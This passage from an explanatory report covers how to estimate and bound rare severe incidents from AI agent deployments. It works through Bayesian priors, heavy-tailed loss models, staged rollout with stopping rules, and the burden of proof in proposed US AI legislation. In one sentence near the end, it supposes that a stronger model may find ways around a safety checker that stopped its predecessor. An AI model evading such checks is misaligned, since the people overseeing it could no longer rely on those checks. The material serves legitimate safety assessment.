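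OpenAI is in the best position to test a single safeguard, because it can change one feature for some of its users and leave everything else the same, but it has no outcome to measure that matters as much as a broken bone. Anthropic's suspension is probably the most effective of the three measures at preventing the incidents it targets. Its wider effect is probably also the hardest to estimate, because the suspension removes the activity along with the risk.

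## Can such an estimate justify deploying or expanding a system?

The same uncertain estimate can be good enough for one decision and nearly useless for another. The invented company might have to make four decisions:

| Decision | What the company needs to know | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the checker | Whether it prevents more harm than it costs | A comparison with unprotected sessions |
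| Remove the checker | How much harm would return without it | A trial removal for a few randomly chosen customers |
| Expand to more customers | How many severe incidents the extra use would cause | The severe rate with the checker on, in similar use |
| Release a stronger model | How the new model fails, and whether the checker still works on it | Tests of the new model, then a limited release |

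### Keeping or removing a safeguard

Suppose the checker costs $2 million a year, and severe incidents would cost an average of $10 million a year without it. The checker pays for itself if it prevents more than 20% of that loss. The company only needs to know whether the reduction is above 20%, not its exact size.

The earlier comparison found three severe incidents with the checker and eight without it, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.23). But an analyst who started with flat priors on both rates would now see an 86% chance that the checker cuts severe incidents by more than 20%. The average reduction under the analyst's posterior is 50%, which is worth $5 million a year if severe losses are about equally large with and without the checker, so keeping it is a good bet.

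Removing the checker is harder to justify. Once every session has it, a year without severe incidents could mean that it works or that nobody needs it. A list of blocked payments doesn't show which explanation is right either. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor brakes a self-driving car, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation.

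People also adapt to safeguards. Customers may have connected larger bank accounts because the checker was there, and staff may have stopped reading payment requests carefully. An estimate made before these changes would understate the harm from removing the checker now.

A trial removal would measure the current effect, but showing that a safeguard does little takes many incidents. If the two groups had equal counts, the company would need about 150 severe incidents in each for the 95% interval to exclude a reduction of 20% or more. Few companies will have that many, and most would stop the trial long before reaching that number. A company is more likely to have a good case for removal if the checker's cost has risen or a newer safeguard catches the same failures.

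### From 50 million sessions to 5 billion

Suppose the company has run 50 million protected sessions without a severe incident and plans to run 5 billion more. By the rule of three, its rate of severe incidents could be as high as 3 per 50 million, which would mean 300 severe incidents in the expansion. To lower that upper limit of 300 to one, the company would need 15 billion sessions without a severe incident, three times as many as it plans to run.

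The figure of 300 is a pessimistic bound, not a forecast. With a flat prior, the expected number of severe incidents is 100, and the chance of at least one is 99%. With the Jeffreys prior, these fall to 50 and 90%. The choice of prior matters this much because the expansion is a hundred times larger than the record.

Whether 300 severe incidents would be tolerable depends on the kind of harm. If the incidents cost $200,000 each on average, the total would be $60 million, or 1.2 cents per session, which the company could add to its price and use to compensate the victims. If each incident were a death, no surcharge would make the expansion acceptable.

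Showing that a safeguard is well worth keeping therefore doesn't justify expanding the system. If the checker cuts the severe incidents caused by an expansion from 600 to 300, the company should keep the checker, but expanding would still cause 300 severe incidents.

### How bad are the worst cases?

Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. It is a reasonable guide for an insurer with thousands of independent policies. But it treats a certain loss of $1 million the same as a 1% chance of losing $100 million, even though a $100 million loss could bankrupt a small company.

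Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. If losses follow a power law beyond the quantile q(1 − p), and γ is below 1, the average loss in the worst share p of cases is

CVaR = q(1 − p) / (1 − γ)

Suppose the company's total losses exceed $50 million in one year out of a hundred:

| γ | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|
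| 0.5 | $100 million |
| 0.8 | $250 million |
| 0.9 | $500 million |
| 1 or more | Infinite |

With $200 million in reserves, the company could cover the losses in an average year of this kind if γ is 0.5, but not if γ is 0.8. The quantile is $50 million in every row.

The expected loss is infinite when γ is 1 or more because larger losses don't become rare fast enough to offset their size. If γ is 1, losses between $10 million and $100 million are ten times rarer than losses between $1 million and $10 million, but also ten times larger, so both ranges add the same amount to the expected loss. Every tenfold range above them adds that amount too, so the sum grows without limit. If γ is above 1, each range adds more than the one below it. If γ is 0.5, each range adds only a tenth as much as the one below it, so the sum stays finite.

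Real losses are finite, because nobody can lose more than they have. But if γ is 1 or more, the expected loss depends heavily on the maximum loss the analyst assumes. Suppose severe losses start at $100,000 and γ is 1.5. The average severe loss is about $1.2 million if losses can't exceed $10 million, and about $6.3 million if they can't exceed $1 billion.

The limit also depends on whose losses count. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so its expected loss may be modest even if the expected loss to its customers and everyone else is enormous. The average of the logged losses can't show whether the expected loss is infinite, since the average of any finite list of losses is finite.

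### When the decision depends on γ

Suppose 25 customers lost more than $100,000 last year, and the company estimates from these losses that γ is 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.7. For $1 million a year, it could add a hard limit that stops any customer from losing more than $1 million. If severe losses follow a power law from $100,000 upward, then

expected yearly saving = 25 × $100,000 × 10^(1 − 1/γ) × γ / (1 − γ)

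| γ | Expected yearly saving | Is the limit worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $5,000 | No |
| 0.5 | $250,000 | No |
| 0.6 | $810,000 | No |
| 0.7 | $2.2 million | Yes |

The limit saves more than it costs only if γ is above about 0.62, which is well inside the interval. At the best estimate, the limit costs four times what it saves, but at the top of the interval the savings are more than twice the cost. If the true γ is 0.5, the company would need about 100 severe losses, or four years of data, to narrow the interval enough to exclude 0.62.

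Averaging over the plausible values of γ doesn't help, because an analyst who gives even a one-in-a-million chance to a γ of 1 or more gets an infinite expected saving and would have to recommend the limit at any price. It makes more sense to fix a maximum possible loss in advance and show the decision for each plausible γ. A small company might still buy the limit as insurance, because it could afford to waste $1 million a year but might not survive a single loss of $50 million.

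### Adding other evidence to the log

A company usually knows more about its system than the log contains. The company can include that knowledge in its estimate with conservative Bayesian inference, the least-favorable-prior method that Zhao and colleagues applied to RAND's question about driverless cars.

Suppose the company was 90% confident before launch that its severe rate was at most ε, one in 10 billion sessions. It now wants to claim that the rate is no higher than some larger number p. After n sessions without a severe incident,

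odds that the claim is true = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n(p − ε))

After 50 million clean sessions, the company can be 95% confident that its rate of severe incidents is below about 1.5 per 100 million sessions, or at most 75 in 5 billion sessions instead of 300. To be 95% confident of at most one in 5 billion, it would need about 7.5 billion clean sessions instead of 15 billion. After only 50 million, its confidence in at most one is still almost exactly 90%, and nearly all of that confidence comes from what the company believed before launch.

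The method also cannot support a claim that the rate is below ε, however long the clean record, because the company stated no belief about rates that low. If a severe incident follows a very long clean record, Zhao and colleagues' result implies that the company needs about 1/ε further clean sessions, here 10 billion, to restore its original claim.

The initial 90% needs a justification, which the company could set out in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The company might argue that the agent will almost never cost a customer more than $100,000, because a payment limit stops large transfers, the checker catches most bad payments below the limit, and staff can freeze an account within an hour. It would need separate evidence for each of these three claims.

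*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference as a way to combine prior confidence with test results. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) goes further by updating the safety case after launch. Its example is a system that must switch off machine-learned perception on demand. Tests before deployment give an initial estimate of how often the switch works, and operating data revise that estimate, which changes the estimated risk for the whole system. This could suit the company well, because the payment limit and the checker might face thousands of bad payments for every severe loss.

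Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. They expect the strongest evidence to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A payment limit written in ordinary code is such a subsystem, but a checker that is itself an AI model is not, and similar checkers have no long track record.

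The problem is worse for the most advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework depends on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits whose methods do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, a developer's 90% estimate is closer to a guess than a measurement.

### Expanding in stages

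In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) observe that under traditional safety engineering, the first unit sold should be safe enough without later changes. They doubt that anyone can show this in advance for self-driving cars. They propose instead to deploy a car when its expected safety is acceptable but still uncertain, as long as feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty.

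The company could do this by making each stage of its expansion as large as all previous use. After n sessions without a severe incident, the upper bound for the next n is three severe incidents. Starting from 50 million sessions, seven stages would bring total use past 5 billion sessions. To lower the bound to one incident per stage, the company would have to limit each stage to a third of all previous use, and it would need 17 stages to reach the same total.

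Staging makes the most difference if the system is dangerous. Suppose the true rate is 3 severe incidents per 50 million sessions, and the company suspends the service at the end of any stage in which one occurs. On average, about 3.3 severe incidents would occur before the suspension, compared with 300 if the company had run all 5 billion sessions without stages.

The company should write its stopping rules before the first stage, because after an incident it will have signed contracts and hired staff for the next one, and it will be tempted to decide that the incident doesn't count. The rules might be:

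- After one severe incident, growth stops until an outside reviewer accepts an explanation and a fix.
- After two, the company returns to the size of the previous stage.
- A rise in near misses above a set level also stops growth, although a fall in near misses never speeds it up.
- Every stage lasts at least three months, plus 60 days for late reports.

The minimum length matters because attacks can come in campaigns. If the company doubled its use every week, it could finish all seven stages before the first campaign began.

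A stop shouldn't automatically be permanent. Even if the true rate is only one severe incident in 5 billion sessions, the chance of at least one during the expansion is 63%. A company that abandoned its product after any severe incident would probably abandon even a product that met its goal.

Staging also assumes that the company can shrink its deployment and that the first severe incident is survivable. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. If a single incident could kill thousands of people, stopping after the first one offers little protection.

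### New users, places and models

All these calculations assume that future sessions will resemble past ones. The first 50 million sessions may have come from enthusiasts who checked the agent's work, and the next 5 billion may come from people who don't. Zhao and colleagues' earlier result was that a little doubt about a new software version can require tens of millions of extra miles of driving. The same applies to a new city.

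They also found that a longer clean record in the first city can increase the driving needed in the second. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. A very long clean record suggests that the first city is exceptionally safe for the car, which makes it easier for the second to be worse. Since the method assumes the least favorable prior, the assessor's 20% doubt grows until it outweighs the reassurance from the clean record.

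*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a milder change, in which the same car drives in the same city but the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Even so, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 in summer. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much winter evidence can count.

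When a robotaxi company enters a new city, insurers have to estimate its crash risk from data gathered elsewhere. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 Waymo crashes, most of them presumably minor, to forecast crash rates in cities with little or no local data. For Miami, the median forecast was 0.68 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold range. The model gives more weight to data from similar cities, but in tests that left out one city at a time, this did no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. Jang estimates that detecting an advantage would require data from about twelve cities.

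The median forecasts for Miami, Denver and Boston look far too low. They range from 0.68 to 1.18, while the observed rates in Waymo's four existing cities range from 2.9 to 10.2. This is probably because the forecasts are based on an average software version, and the model's estimate of the dominant version's crash rate is about six times that average. An insurer who set prices by the medians would probably charge too little.

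A new model is a bigger change than a new city. In Jang's estimates, a one-standard-deviation difference between software versions multiplies the crash rate by about 2.8, compared with 1.5 for cities. The comparison is rough because there were only three versions and Waymo publishes its mileage by city. But it fits the problem with releasing a stronger model, which may take on longer jobs, get access to more accounts and find ways around a checker that stopped its predecessor. The company has little reason to be 90% confident that such a model is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work.

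For a new model, the company should therefore rely mainly on new evidence. It could run the old and new models on the same recorded attacks, pay people to try to defeat the checker, and restart its staged expansion at a small scale. Even Waymo, with its long record, calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

### Explicit guesses and false precision

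One view is that companies and regulators have to decide anyway, so an explicit extrapolation is better than a hunch. An insurer can't wait for ten years of crashes in Miami before quoting a price. Refusing to extrapolate also involves assumptions. A company that prepares only for losses as large as the worst on record has in effect assumed that nothing worse will happen. An explicit model at least lets critics find the weak step. Jang argues that a regulator could ask which existing cities influenced the rate for a new one and get a numerical answer. Critics can see the problem with the medians only because the paper published its estimates.

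The opposing view is that precise-looking tail estimates are easy to misuse. A company can choose the threshold, unit of exposure and prior that suit it, and may leave out the uncertainty interval when it presents the estimate to its board or the press. Even a cautious analysis can make a system look too safe if it misapplies a worst-case prior or relies on coarse logs.

The first view is right that nobody can avoid extrapolating, but the second gives good reason to demand more of an estimate when the decision is hard to reverse. If the company buys the $1 million loss limit because it overestimated γ, it wastes some money and can cancel next year. But if it releases a model's weights because it underestimated γ, it can't correct the mistake.

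### Who must prove what

The burden of proof matters because, when severe incidents are this rare, neither the company nor the government can prove its case from the log alone. The company's record of 50 million clean sessions is far from enough to prove that its expansion will cause no more than one severe incident. The government couldn't use the record to prove that the expansion will cause more than one, because with no incidents the lower bound on the rate is zero.

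Under the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, the developer largely decides what evidence is enough. California's SB 53 requires disclosure and incident reporting, but not state approval before a model's release. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked it to let the government set binding standards instead and to require independent audits (ARI, 2026).

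Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal proposals that were pending in early December 2026. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what has to happen first:

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards |
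| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act puts the burden most clearly on the developer, because a model without approval can't go on sale. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act leaves more of the burden with the government, which would have to decide that a model is dangerous and intervene.

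The SAFE AI Act divides the burden of proof between companies and the government. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of its sponsors, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But to use the bill's emergency power, the government would presumably have to establish that a model poses "a serious and immediate danger".

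The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would let officials block a model only if they showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Officials could seldom use an incident log to meet this test before a catastrophe, because a log contains only what has already happened.

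There is a good argument that developers should bear the burden of proof, because they have the logs, know the exposure and can run the experiments. But a law that required proof from the log alone would block nearly every large deployment, including safe ones. A workable standard has to specify which other evidence counts, how confident the developer must be, and how large the first stage of deployment may be.

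According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. Until then, it would mostly be up to the government to show that a model is dangerous. After that, developers would have to show that their models meet the Act's standards.
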